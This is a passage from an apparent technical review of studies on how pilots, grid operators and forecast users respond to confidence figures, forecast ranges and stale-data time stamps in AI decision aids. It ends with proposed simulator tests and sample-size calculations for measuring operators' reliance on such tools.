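Developers face this choice too: they can state a tool's overall accuracy in a manual or show its confidence in each piece of advice. These pilots did better when the display showed confidence in each piece of advice. The study is stronger evidence than an interview or a rating because the researchers counted stalls and the participants were professionals who had to fly the aircraft while using the display. But each group had only 15 pilots, and someone flying 28 test approaches is likely to be more alert to icing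 than a pilot at the end of an ordinary working day.

### Weather radar older than its label

Aviation also has a well-documented problem with data age. Many pilots of small aircraft see weather radar on a cockpit screen that receives it by data link. The picture is a mosaic of scans from many ground radars in the US network, NEXRAD. Hughes (2018), a writer for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that composing the mosaic can take 5 to 15 minutes and sending it to the cockpit up to 5 more. The time stamp may account only for the sending delay.

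The US accident investigation board, the NTSB, warned pilots in a safety alert (NTSB, 2012, revised 2015) that the oldest data in a weather radar mosaic can, in extreme cases, be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown on the screen. The NTSB had recently investigated two fatal accidents in which such images were available to pilots near fast-developing weather.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes an accident that killed a pilot and four passengers when their aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower. The last three radar pictures should each have displayed an age of one minute, but they showed conditions from about six, seven and eight minutes earlier. Hughes notes that a new thunderstorm cell can become deadly within five or ten minutes.

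The mosaic resembles a state estimate stamped only with the time it was last calculated. In one respect this is worse than showing no age, because a pilot who checks the age is reassured even when the underlying data are old.

Warnings about the delay in cockpit NEXRAD weather radar pictures haven't solved the problem. Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues (2022) say in *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* that the pictures are often 15 minutes old and that pilots put themselves at risk by reading them as current. An Aviation Week writer thinks practically every pilot now knows about the delay, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD, eight of them losses of control in flight. These cases show that the mistake can be fatal, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the flights on which an old picture did no harm.

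### Whether pilots notice and use the age

The form of a time stamp affects how well people read it. In a laboratory test, 21 participants compared pairs of radar pictures and judged how old each picture was and which was more recent. The time stamps gave an age in minutes, a clock time or Coordinated Universal Time, the standard in aviation. Participants were fastest and most accurate with the age in minutes, however long the delay. They did particularly badly with Coordinated Universal Time when the delay was long. This supports including "20 min ago" next to "measured 14:00" on an operator's screen, but participants only read the time stamps and made no decisions about a flight.

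Pilots compare sources when they have more than one. In a simulation with 15 two-pilot crews, the data-linked radar picture sometimes disagreed with the aircraft's own radar. The crews trusted their own radar more but still used the other picture, and they often chose to fly around the weather. A control-room operator with a stale meter reading may have no second source to check it against, unless the company has installed another meter or somebody can go and look.

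Experiments on weather displays have also repeatedly found that people who know about a hazard can still misjudge it. The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from severe thunderstorms. In *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior*, Ahlstrom and Racine (2020) gave 50 private pilots in a simulator a timer that counted down to the moment they would come within 20 miles of a storm. The timer appeared 10 miles before that point for half the pilots and 20 miles before it for the rest. The earlier warning made no important difference, and both groups flew much closer to the storms than the FAA advises.

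In an earlier experiment that Ahlstrom and Racine review, pilots agreed with the 20-mile rule and said they intended to follow it. On average they came within about 5 nautical miles of the storms, with or without a weather display that included a reminder. The researchers concluded that the pilots could not judge the distance. The display did help pilots avoid areas of very poor visibility. Those who had it entered such areas 8 times, compared with 15 times for those without it.

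These experiments tested distance to a storm and reminders, so they are only indirect evidence about data age. They suggest that a correct number may not be enough when the user has to work out what it implies. An operator who sees "20 min ago" has to estimate how much the flow could have changed since then, and people are probably no better at that than pilots are at judging distance from a map. The tool can do that calculation and show the chance of an overload beside the age.

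It is still unclear whether showing the pilots the true age of the oldest data would have changed their routes. To find out, researchers would have to show some pilots that age and others the misleading one, and compare where they flew.

### What is likely to carry over to a control room

Operators would probably respond to a confidence signal in the same direction as the people in these experiments. Students and online volunteers followed advice more readily when the stated confidence was higher, and pilots flew more safely when they could see confidence change. It is much harder to predict how much a signal would help operators, because their work differs in several ways from the tasks in the experiments.

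The scripted AI system in the logic puzzles was wrong half the time. In the puzzles where the confidence labels matched correctness, every low-confidence suggestion was wrong, so a participant could reject them all without losing any correct advice. Suppose instead that a control-room tool is rarely wrong. Of 1,000 pieces of advice, it marks 100 as low confidence, and 90 of those are right. It marks the other 900 as high confidence, and 895 of those are right. An operator who rejects all the low-confidence advice avoids 10 mistakes but loses 90 correct recommendations, so the label is useful here mainly as a reason to check the advice.

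Rare errors are also hard to learn from. If the tool gives advice five times a shift, its 15 mistakes are spread over 200 shifts, or about a year's work. The participants who solved logic puzzles, by contrast, saw ten wrong suggestions in one sitting. An operator is unlikely to discover from experience that advice given with 90% confidence is right only 80% of the time, so someone else has to track the tool's accuracy and tell the control room.

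**Months of exposure.** The experiments with online volunteers and students lasted an hour or less, or covered at most a few hundred decisions. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper for the US Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews what is known about how trust changes over time. People react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes, and their trust changes less and less as they gain experience with a system of constant reliability. When reliability changes, trust can lag well behind.

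An operator who has used a forecast successfully for two years could therefore be slow to notice that it has become unreliable since a data centre opened nearby. Marusich and colleagues note that most studies measured trust only once, or used systems whose reliability never changed, so there is little direct evidence on how trust adjusts when reliability changes. They cite recent work in which warning people when their trust seemed too high or too low helped them adjust faster. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people who work under risk and time pressure need to keep adjusting their reliance as a system's performance changes.

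Operators know far more about their grid than the volunteers knew about strangers' incomes, and they can check advice against other screens. This should help them catch wrong advice, but it could also make them reject correct advice if they behave like the confident participants who turned down most of the share-price predictions. The experiment with instructor pilots is the best evidence that professionals can benefit from a changing confidence figure, but the pilots used an aid for a specific emergency, not one that gives advice all day.

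People solved the puzzles on their own devices, with nothing else to attend to. An operator who is busy and short of time might ignore the confidence figure, or might rely on it as a shortcut, which would make calibration more important. The icing experiment is encouraging because the pilots had to read the display while flying.

Another difference is that participants in the puzzle, meal-planning, share-price and income experiments had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI system's, while control-room software normally shows the advice as soon as it is ready. Marusich and colleagues list answering first as one of several techniques for making people think before they accept advice, and they cite evidence that such techniques lead to better decisions. Over-reliance could therefore be worse in a control room than in these experiments, even with the same display.

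**Teams.** Nearly all participants decided alone, while operators discuss a problem with colleagues and hand it over at the end of a shift. A colleague may notice something the first operator missed. But the research on which Li and colleagues based their experiment found that people who make decisions together also become more alike in how confident they are. Three operators who have seen the same 90% could therefore reassure one another without any of them checking the line. A shift supervisor could guard against this by asking one of them to assess the line before looking at the tool's advice.

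## What studies with energy operators and forecast users show

Studies set in the energy industry are closer to an operator's work than studies that use logic puzzles or share prices, but they offer less evidence about confidence signals. Researchers who worked with experienced operators tested whole tools without varying a confidence signal. Those who varied one recruited members of the public, or players whose jobs they did not know, and neither group of researchers varied the age of the data.

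### Who took part and what varied

Two of the tools tested recommend actions. One is ACAT, a neural network that proposes fixes for the overloads that contingency analysis predicts. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of it. The other is TenneT's GridOptions. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it with all of the tool's eight users. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos then asked TenneT operators to think aloud at work and used what they heard to design a successor, which they describe in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026). The European project AI4REALNET funded both TenneT studies.

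Other researchers tested forecasts. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) describes a game, run under the International Energy Agency's wind programme, in which players sold a wind farm's output as a storm approached. The webinar *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty?* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2021) gave early results from a second version. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), members of the public played a grid operator who must decide whether to switch off a circuit in high wind.

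| Study | Who took part | Signal shown | Did researchers vary the signal? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT, Wenskovitch and colleagues | One research engineer with utility experience | None described | No, only whether ACAT was available | Time, actions, heart rate, trust ratings |
| GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues | 8 senior operators, 3 of them in both rounds | No confidence signal described; operators picked the version of the data | No | Completed tasks, steps taken, workload, usability, trust ratings |
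| Successor to GridOptions, Koster and colleagues | Senior and regional operators, in two sessions | None under test | No | What operators said while working |
| Paper-mill prototype | 4 mill operators | Confidence percentage and blurred range | No | Opinions and understanding |
| First wind game, Möhrlen and colleagues | 120 anonymous players | Forecast range | Yes, always after single-line forecasts | Choices and income |
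| Second wind game, Möhrlen and colleagues | 50 players in the early results | Forecast range | Yes, in random order | Choices, income, players' confidence in themselves |
| Power shutoff, Fygenson and colleagues | 923 members of the public, in three experiments | Forecast range and forecasters' confidence | Yes | Whether players switched off the circuit |

The operator studies show whether people can use a tool and what hinders them, but not whether a confidence figure would help them accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

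### A recommender that the participant mostly ignored

If contingency analysis shows, for example, that losing one transformer would overload a line, ACAT suggests a sequence of control actions that should prevent the overload. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested an early version in PNNL's simulated control room.

Only one person took part, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the test took so long. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time operation, but he was not working shifts at the time. He played the transmission operator, the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator at once.

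After a training session he worked through six scenarios, once with ACAT and once without it, on different days. In each trial of about ten minutes, he had to find the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out on the simulated grid. The task follows Greitzer and Podmore's 2008 PNNL model of how operators make decisions. In Leyli-abadi and colleagues' summary of that line of work, operators pick up cues from the grid and mentally simulate an action before taking it.

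An overload usually has several acceptable remedies, so the researchers could not simply mark the participant's answers right or wrong. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) sets out other measures. One counts how much the participant changed on the grid, such as by starting generators or moving output. Another adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits afterwards. An operator who rejects the AI's remedy and finds a better one gets credit under these measures, but would not if the researchers only counted agreements with the AI.

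Without ACAT, he was slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions, but neither difference was statistically significant. He tended to disregard ACAT's recommendations and worked from the operations manual and his own knowledge. This made the two conditions much more alike than intended, so the similar results are weak evidence of what would happen if someone followed the advice.

ACAT may still have added to the operator's mental effort. The researchers measured variation in the time between his heartbeats, which falls when people concentrate harder. It began to fall slightly earlier in the trials with ACAT than in those without. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he was scrutinising recommendations he did not trust. Later in the trials his mental load was high with or without ACAT, because by then he was telling other people which steps to take, and ACAT did not help with that. A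 confidence figure would have given him more to read in the early minutes, so it would need to save more checking than it added.

His reasons for ignoring ACAT had little to do with uncertainty. ACAT identified locations by their numbers in the computer model, but operators know substations by name, so they had to translate each recommendation. Some recommendations also went against normal operating practice. Showing 90% confidence beside such an action would not have made it acceptable, even if the figure was the correct probability that the action would remove the overload. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should consider improving its performance too.

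### Whether operators can work GridOptions

GridOptions looks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to switch substation connections to relieve it. Viebahn and colleagues tested it in TenneT's control room with one operator at a time. All eight senior operators who use the tool first did 11 small tasks. Four completed everything unaided, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100.

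Three of the eight then carried out broader tasks while the researchers recorded their actions. Two had done very well in the earlier tasks. The third had done less well, and the researchers included them in case familiarity affected the results. These three rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and their workload at zero.

A workload of zero mainly shows that the test was easy. Planning for the next day's congestion in a quiet session leaves plenty of time to think, and the same tool could feel very different with alarms sounding. Viebahn and colleagues say that a more stressful situation might give different results.

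The researchers also left out situations in which the AI proposes a poor solution, so their test cannot show whether operators would catch one. The designers of GridOptions argue that its range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is plausible because an operator who compares options has to look at their effects. Two of the five researchers work at TenneT, which makes an independent test with deliberate errors more valuable.

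In the recordings, the operator chooses a day and a version of the data before looking at any results, and that choice determines everything on the later screens. If an operator at 14:00 opened the 10:00 version by mistake, the overview, the list of overloaded lines and the proposed remedies would all use the 10:00 data. They would agree with each other, so comparing screens would not reveal the mistake. Every later screen should therefore show the age of the chosen version. All three operators followed the expected sequence, and the researchers did not test what happens after a wrong choice.

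Because they already knew the switching actions, operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open a drawing of the substation and check exactly which switches to operate. Skipping them saves time on familiar remedies, but an operator with this habit could miss an unfamiliar step in a remedy that looks routine.

### Which signal matters at which time

In their sessions with TenneT's operators, Koster and colleagues found that decisions depended heavily on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was. Operators have time to explore a day ahead, when the forecasts disagree, but have to act fast close to real time, when the situation is much clearer.

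Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each period:

- A day ahead, the operator compares diverging forecasts and asks the AI to test whether a remedy for one also works in another.
- During the day, operator and AI build a plan in stages, and the software warns the operator when conditions move outside the limits the plan allows for.
- In real time, after an unexpected failure, the operator narrows the search to one region, and the AI returns options for immediate use.

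Uncertainty takes different forms in day-ahead planning and real-time operation. Suppose tomorrow's weather forecasts split into two groups, one with strong wind in the north and one with strong sun in the south. A single confidence figure for tomorrow's flow would be low and not very helpful, but a remedy that keeps the line within its limit in both scenarios is useful whichever forecast is right. The day-ahead display should therefore show which scenarios a remedy works in. In real time, a reading that is 20 minutes old can make the advice wrong, so the display should show data age more prominently.

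The prototype covers the next 48 hours. Two menus let the operator choose a forecast by its source and the time it was made. This is better than an undated forecast, but it does not show the age of the weather data, which can be hours older than the forecast based on it.

No test with operators has yet shown that the prototype works. Koster and colleagues developed it from a requirements analysis and imagined scenarios, and they present it as a first step. In a master's thesis on the same subject, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), Koster notes that operators already have to gather information from several fragmented systems. A separate window for confidence and data age would add one more source for them to check.

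### Selling wind power before a storm

Wind farms shut down in very strong winds, usually at around 25 metres per second. If the owner has already sold the farm's full output for that period, it has to buy replacement power. In the wind game, players chose between selling 100% and 50% of an offshore farm's output for the next day.

| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
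| Sell 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

If a shutdown has probability p, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000p on average, and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500p. The two are equal when p is one third, so a player who wants the highest average income should sell half whenever p is higher than that. This is the cost-loss rule again, with a higher threshold than in the line example.

For each case, players first saw three separate forecasts of the farm's power and one of the wind speed, each drawn as a single line, and made a choice. They then saw graphs with ranges calculated from 75 weather forecasts, and could keep or change their choice. The journal article gives the number of cases as 20, but slides from the time give it as 12.

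After seeing the ranges, players changed their choice in 18% of cases, and 91% of players changed at least one choice. Möhrlen and Fleischhut (2020), in *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative*, report that players then earned slightly more and made more correct decisions and fewer risky ones. IEA Wind's *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (2020) reports that, of 105 players analysed, 70% had an equal or better final result and 30% had a worse one.

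The best result with ranges was 27,500 and the best without them was 25,000. A player could gain the same 2,500 by selling everything instead of half in a single case without a shutdown, so the difference shows very little. Income among the middle half of players varied about a third less when they had seen the ranges. Möhrlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people made more similar decisions, which would help a company whose staff work in shifts. But selling half reduces the swing in possible results from 10,000 to 2,500 per case, so some of the narrower spread could reflect greater caution.

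The main weakness is that everyone saw the ranges second, so the improvement may partly come from having another look. The order could also have hidden some of the benefit, because people are often reluctant to change a decision they have already made. Möhrlen and Fleischhut warned at the time that this was not yet a structured experiment.

### Ranges that are hard to read

The game also shows that players can have the right information and still struggle to use it. In one of IEA Wind's examples, the wind-speed graph showed the 80th percentile above 25 metres per second, which means at least a 20% chance of wind above that speed in that hour. That alone was not enough reason to sell half. The power graph showed a more than 33% chance of a shutdown, which was high enough to justify selling half. The graphs can differ because turbines respond to gusts as well as average wind, and shutdowns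 can begin at about 21 metres per second.

Players also had to judge whether a shutdown would occur at any time in the period, but the graphs gave a separate range for each hour. The chance of a shutdown over the whole period is at least as high as in the riskiest hour, and often higher. Showing "38% chance of a shutdown tomorrow" would have avoided both problems. An operator who has to work out the chance of an overload from hourly ranges would face the same difficulty.

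A narrow range can mislead people. In *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience*, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa describe a case in which the forecasts showed little uncertainty and players took the risk, wrongly expecting no shutdown. This suggests that people treat a narrow range as a guarantee, which would be dangerous if the range is narrow only because the model's data didn't include such conditions. One case does not show that the ranges were badly calibrated, since unlikely events do happen.

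The second game has a better design because each player makes 20 decisions with single-line forecasts and 20 with ranges, in random order, so researchers can compare the two kinds of forecast fairly. After every decision, players state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, and then learn what happened. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether ranges improve people's judgement of their own decisions. The webinar covers early results from 50 people but reports only a "similar tendency" to the first game. A later conference abstract by Möhrlen, in *Extreme Event Decision-Making in high-wind penetration Energy Systems*, describes a version with 22 cases but gives no figures. Slides from IEA Wind (2024) still list evaluating the game as a next step.

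### How trading differs from control

Nobody knows how many players in the first game were traders or operators, because it was open to the public and the organisers recorded nothing about who played. They did present the game as a study of how professionals decide, and they announced it to people in wind forecasting.

A trader's choice also doesn't affect the storm or whether the farm shuts down, so the game can show afterwards what the other choice would have earned. But an operator's remedy changes the flow, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the remedy was necessary.

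A trader can accept a loss today if the same rule earns more over a year, but a grid operator may not be able to accept even one cascading failure. The game's players also had only two choices, no deadline and nothing else to watch. All their forecasts came from a weather model run at midnight the day before, so the game cannot show how people respond to old data.

In 2022, Möhrlen and colleagues wrote that the energy management systems in use could not work with probabilistic forecasts because they expected a single value at each step. Where that is still true, an operator may read a range on one screen and then have to pick one number from it to run a study on another, however well the range is displayed.

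### Switching off a circuit in high wind

When strong wind threatens to push trees into power lines, some utilities switch off circuits to prevent fires. This leaves customers without power, so utilities treat it as a last resort. Fygenson and colleagues gave people recruited online a version of this decision. Each graph showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, with a band containing the middle 50% of forecasts. Participants had to decide whether to leave the circuit on or switch it off before the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

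Players earned 5 cents for each correct decision. Switching the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed the limit cost 10. If p is the chance of passing the limit, switching off earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving the circuit on earns 5 − 15p. The two are equal at 35%. Players should therefore have left the circuit on at a 25% chance and switched it off at 50%, two of the levels the researchers used.

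Earlier studies that Fygenson and colleagues review found that people were more cautious with a 95% band than with a 50% band for the same kind of forecast, probably because they looked at whether the band crossed the limit. The 50% band suits the game because a quarter of outcomes lie above its upper edge. Someone who switches off whenever the band crosses the limit therefore does so whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 25%, which is the right decision at every level the researchers tested.

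That shortcut can fail when the costs change. In the earlier line example, the remedy was worth its cost if the chance of an overload was above 10%, and the evening forecast gave a 20% chance. The 50% band ends at 996 MW, just below the 1,000 MW limit, so an operator using the shortcut would wrongly do nothing. An 80% band, which leaves 10% of outcomes above its upper edge, would run from 949 to 1,011 MW. It would cross the limit and lead the operator to act. If operators will judge by whether a band crosses a limit, designers should choose the band to match the threshold for action.

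In the first of the three experiments, some graphs included a line of text saying that forecasters had high or low confidence in the prediction. This label changed players' decisions, as it had in earlier research with simpler forecasts. Adding a warning about the model or its inputs to a numerical range on a control-room display is similar.

The experiment measured whether people responded to the label, but it could not show whether they responded well, because the researchers set the outcomes to match the percentages in the graphs. A player who ignored the label would apparently have lost nothing. In a control room, a "low confidence" label should mean that the numbers beside it are less reliable, but operators still have to guess how much less. Where developers can estimate the effect, as with an old reading whose likely drift they know, widening the range is clearer than adding a label.

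The other two experiments compared text with symbols below the graph and with changes to the band's colour, transparency or outline. Several of the visual versions affected decisions about as much as text did. Fygenson and colleagues caution that blur can hide exactly where a band ends. When a line is near its limit, the operator may be looking at that edge, so it should stay sharp.

These results come from participants who weren't required to know about power grids. Fygenson and colleagues chose them for a comparison of displays and do not assume that experts would behave the same way. An operator who has worked with a forecaster for years might give more or less weight to that forecaster's general confidence.

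### Trust ratings and actual behaviour

People's use of a tool can match their stated trust in it without showing that they rely on it correctly. The engineer who tested ACAT gave it average ratings between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 on the different components of trust, and generally trusted the operating procedures more. He then mostly ignored its recommendations, which was consistent with his ratings. This was under-reliance if the recommendations were good, but he was right to reject them if they matched operating practice as poorly as he thought. The published comparison does not separate good recommendations from bad ones, so readers cannot tell whether he relied on the tool too little.

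At TenneT, operators' ratings matched their behaviour less closely. The eight operators scored 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in and acceptance of AI. They had little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them and disagreed about how much explanation they needed. Yet the three whose work the researchers recorded used GridOptions almost exactly as its designers had intended. They were doing the tasks they were given in a test, so this shows that they could use the tool, but not that they would act on its advice. It would be more informative to measure how often operators carry out an option from GridOptions on an ordinary day, and how those options turn out compared with the ones they reject.

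No player in the wind game wanted to decide from single-line power forecasts alone, yet seeing the ranges changed fewer than one in five choices. A range is useful even when it confirms a decision, and in many cases both kinds of forecast probably pointed to the same choice. A company that asked these players whether they wanted ranges would have found unanimous support, but it would not have learned about the case in which a narrow range led them to take the wrong risk.

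## Testing the signals with operators and checking them in service

The researchers who tested AI tools with energy operators did not vary the age of the data or compare how often operators accepted right and wrong advice. A company can do both in its training simulator. Instructors always know the true state of the simulated grid, so they can freeze a meter's reading, let the real flow rise and see which operators notice, without risk to customers.

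### A test in the training simulator

To test whether showing data age helps its operators, a company can build two versions of the display. Both show the tool's advice and confidence figure, but only one shows the age of the important readings. The company assigns operators to the versions at random and keeps everything else the same.

The advice can be right or wrong, the confidence high or low, and the data fresh or old, which gives eight combinations. If each appeared equally often, advice marked 90% would be wrong half the time. Operators would notice this and reasonably ignore the figure. The schedule below gives each operator 70 cases and keeps the confidence figure accurate as long as the data are fresh.

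| Data | Stated confidence | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 36 cases | 4 cases |
| Fresh | 60% | 6 cases | 4 cases |
| Old | 90% | 5 cases | 10 cases |
| Old | 60% | 3 cases | 2 cases |

The ten cases of wrong advice with 90% confidence and old data are the most dangerous. They follow the line example with the frozen meter, but should involve different lines and faults so that operators can't learn to recognise them. The test should also include correct advice based on old data. Otherwise, operators could do well by rejecting all advice based on old data, and the test wouldn't show the harm of rejecting correct advice.

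In each grid situation, some operators should receive right advice and others wrong advice. Otherwise, some combinations may contain harder problems than others, as may have happened in the logic-puzzle experiment. A trial in the ACAT study took about ten minutes. At that length per case, the whole test takes nearly 12 hours, so it has to be spread over several training days.

### What to measure

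The main results are the shares of right and wrong advice that operators accept. An operator who accepts "no action needed" looks the same as one who hasn't read it, so operators should record a decision in every case, even a decision to do nothing. If one version of the display withdraws advice when the data are old, the test should count what the operator did about the line, since there is no advice to accept.

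The time to notice old data runs from when a reading passes its allowed age until the operator mentions the problem, opens the details or calls someone. Any report of the average time should also give the number of operators who never noticed, because leaving them out makes a display look far better than it is. If four operators in ten notice after 1, 2, 2 and 3 minutes and the other six never do, the average of two minutes covers only the four who noticed.

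Observers should record which checks operators make before they act, as well as how many, because a phone call can expose a frozen meter that a simulation may miss. They should also record checks made when the advice is right and the data is fresh, because these show how much extra work the display creates.

To assess the effect on the grid, the company can reuse the measures that Wenskovitch and colleagues chose for ACAT: the time until a remedy is in place, the amount the operator changed, and the total amount by which equipment is outside its limits. In a test with frozen meters, the software must calculate that total from the simulator's true flows, because the operator's screen may show no violation.

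The company can measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. It can also measure heart-rate variability, as Wenskovitch and colleagues did. Plain heart rate is a poor substitute because it rose with workload in some of the studies they cite and fell in others.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

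A trust questionnaire gives the tool one score, but appropriate reliance depends on both how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 4 out of 5. One accepts 95% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, and the other accepts 95% of both. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between them, although the second operator catches only 5% of the tool's mistakes.

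A trust score also mixes three kinds of trust that Wenskovitch and colleagues distinguish: a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust that depends on the present situation, and trust learned from experience with a system. A good data-age display should lower trust in one piece of advice at 14:20 without lowering trust in the tool. An average score taken at the end of the day would not show whether it had done so.

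Asking operators to grade each piece of advice has a similar weakness. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a language-model assistant in a control room at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and these marks would be used to calculate the assistant's accuracy rate. But an operator who accepts wrong advice without noticing the error will mark it correct. The proposal also treats fewer manual interventions per shift as a sign of success, although over-reliance on the assistant could also reduce interventions.

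Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why operators behaved as they did, for example because they distrust a badly maintained sensor.

### How many operators the test needs

Suppose operators accept 40% of the dangerous wrong advice with the old display, and the company hopes that showing data age will cut this to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of independent decisions needed with each display is

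$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.3. The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The top comes to about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, so the company needs about 82 decisions per display.

Ten decisions by one operator are not independent, because a trusting operator will tend to accept wrong advice repeatedly. If the correlation between one operator's decisions is 0.2, the company must multiply the 82 decisions per display by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. It then needs about 230 decisions per display, which requires 23 operators for each display and 46 in all. TenneT, by comparison, had eight operators using GridOptions when Viebahn and colleagues evaluated it.

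The company can only guess the correlation until it has data. The test would need 12 operators per display if the correlation were 0.05, and 38 if it were 0.4. Giving each operator more cases helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.2, the test still needs 20 operators per display with 20 dangerous cases each, and it would need at least 17 however many cases each operator saw.

A control room with eight operators could put four on each display, but it would then have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 20%. It has better options:

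- **Every operator uses both displays.** Each person is then compared with themselves. If operators are equally trusting with both displays, apart from the effect of the display itself, about seven are enough. If that tendency carries over only by half, the test needs about 15. Half should start with each display, but what they learn from one may still affect how they use the other.
- **Several companies run the same test.** They need the same cases and definitions, and the analysis has to allow for differences between control rooms.
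- **The company looks for serious failures instead of comparing displays.** Eight operators with ten dangerous cases each provide the equivalent of about 29 independent decisions. If nobody accepts any of the wrong advice, the true rate could still be about 10%. If several accept it, the display needs more work, whatever the exact rate.

### Too many errors in the test

In the schedule above, 20 of the 70 pieces of advice are wrong (29%). If the real tool is wrong 5% of the time, operators in the test will see errors about six times as often as usual. They will probably become suspicious and catch mistakes that they would miss on an ordinary shift. Including 20 errors at the real rate would take 400 cases per operator, or about 67 hours in the simulator.

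A company can reduce the distortion by starting with a long run of mostly right advice and spreading the errors over months of normal training. It should also look separately at the first dangerous case each operator meets, before the errors have made anyone warier. That case is the closest the test comes to normal work, but it gives only one decision per operator, so it will rarely settle the matter.

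The company then has to weight the results by how often each kind of advice occurs in service. Suppose the new display reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20% but also reduces acceptance of right advice from 95% to 90%. In a test with equal numbers of each, correct decisions rise from 78% to 85%. In service, if 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, operators would accept 10 fewer wrong recommendations but reject about 48 more right ones. The display is worth having only if accepting a wrong recommendation does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The ratio may well be higher than that for an overload that could spread, but it probably isn't for a slightly inefficient power-station schedule.

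### What changes with repeated use

Operators who have used a tool for six months may respond to it differently from those who first saw it last week. Wang and Baiocchi's *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (July 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with use. Most of the trials were medical, but the method the paper proposes also applies to other fields.

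They separate several effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for operators' decisions six months after a tool enters service:

| Operator's experience | Advice shown today | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the tool | No | 70% |
| Never used the tool | Yes | 82% |
| Six months of use | Yes | 76% |
| Six months of use | No | 64% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 12 points, from 70% to 82%. The habituation effect is a loss of 6 points, because experienced users do worse with the advice than newcomers. The overall benefit is therefore 6 points. The skilling effect, which compares people who lose the tool after six months with people who never had it, is also a loss of 6 points. This suggests that operators have lost some of their own skill. A test during the first week would show the 12-point gain but miss both losses.

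If a tool makes decisions worse at first but better with practice, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use it for real decisions. If an initial benefit shrinks, they suggest regular refresher training or giving advice only on the decisions where it helps most. These effects don't show whether a benefit shrank because people accepted too much advice or ignored too much, so they recommend follow-up interviews. A company that measures acceptance of right and wrong advice separately can see much of this directly, because growing over-reliance raises both rates and growing disregard lowers both.

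Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects with what they call a stepped double wedge trial. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten people to have one on each schedule, and far more for reliable results. If there are few participants, they suggest considering a simpler trial in which each person always or never has the tool, although this shows only the overall effect. Switching the advice on and off from one decision to the next gives biased results if people's decisions steadily improve or worsen with exposure.

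The method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout and that one person's use does not affect another's decisions. Operators who share a desk and talk about the tool would break the second assumption. A small control room will probably have to settle for repeating the simulator test after one, six and twelve months, including one session without the tool each time. These tests will show whether performance has changed, but without a group that never used the tool, the control room can't be sure why.

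### What to record in service

Once the tool is in use, the company needs a record of every piece of advice:

- the message exactly as it appeared, with the time and any warning or withdrawal;
- the confidence figure and the event it referred to;
- each input's value, measurement time, arrival time and quality flag;
- the versions of the AI model and grid model, and the allowed age of each input;
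- what the operator did, which checks came first, and the reason for any rejection;
- what happened on the grid afterwards.

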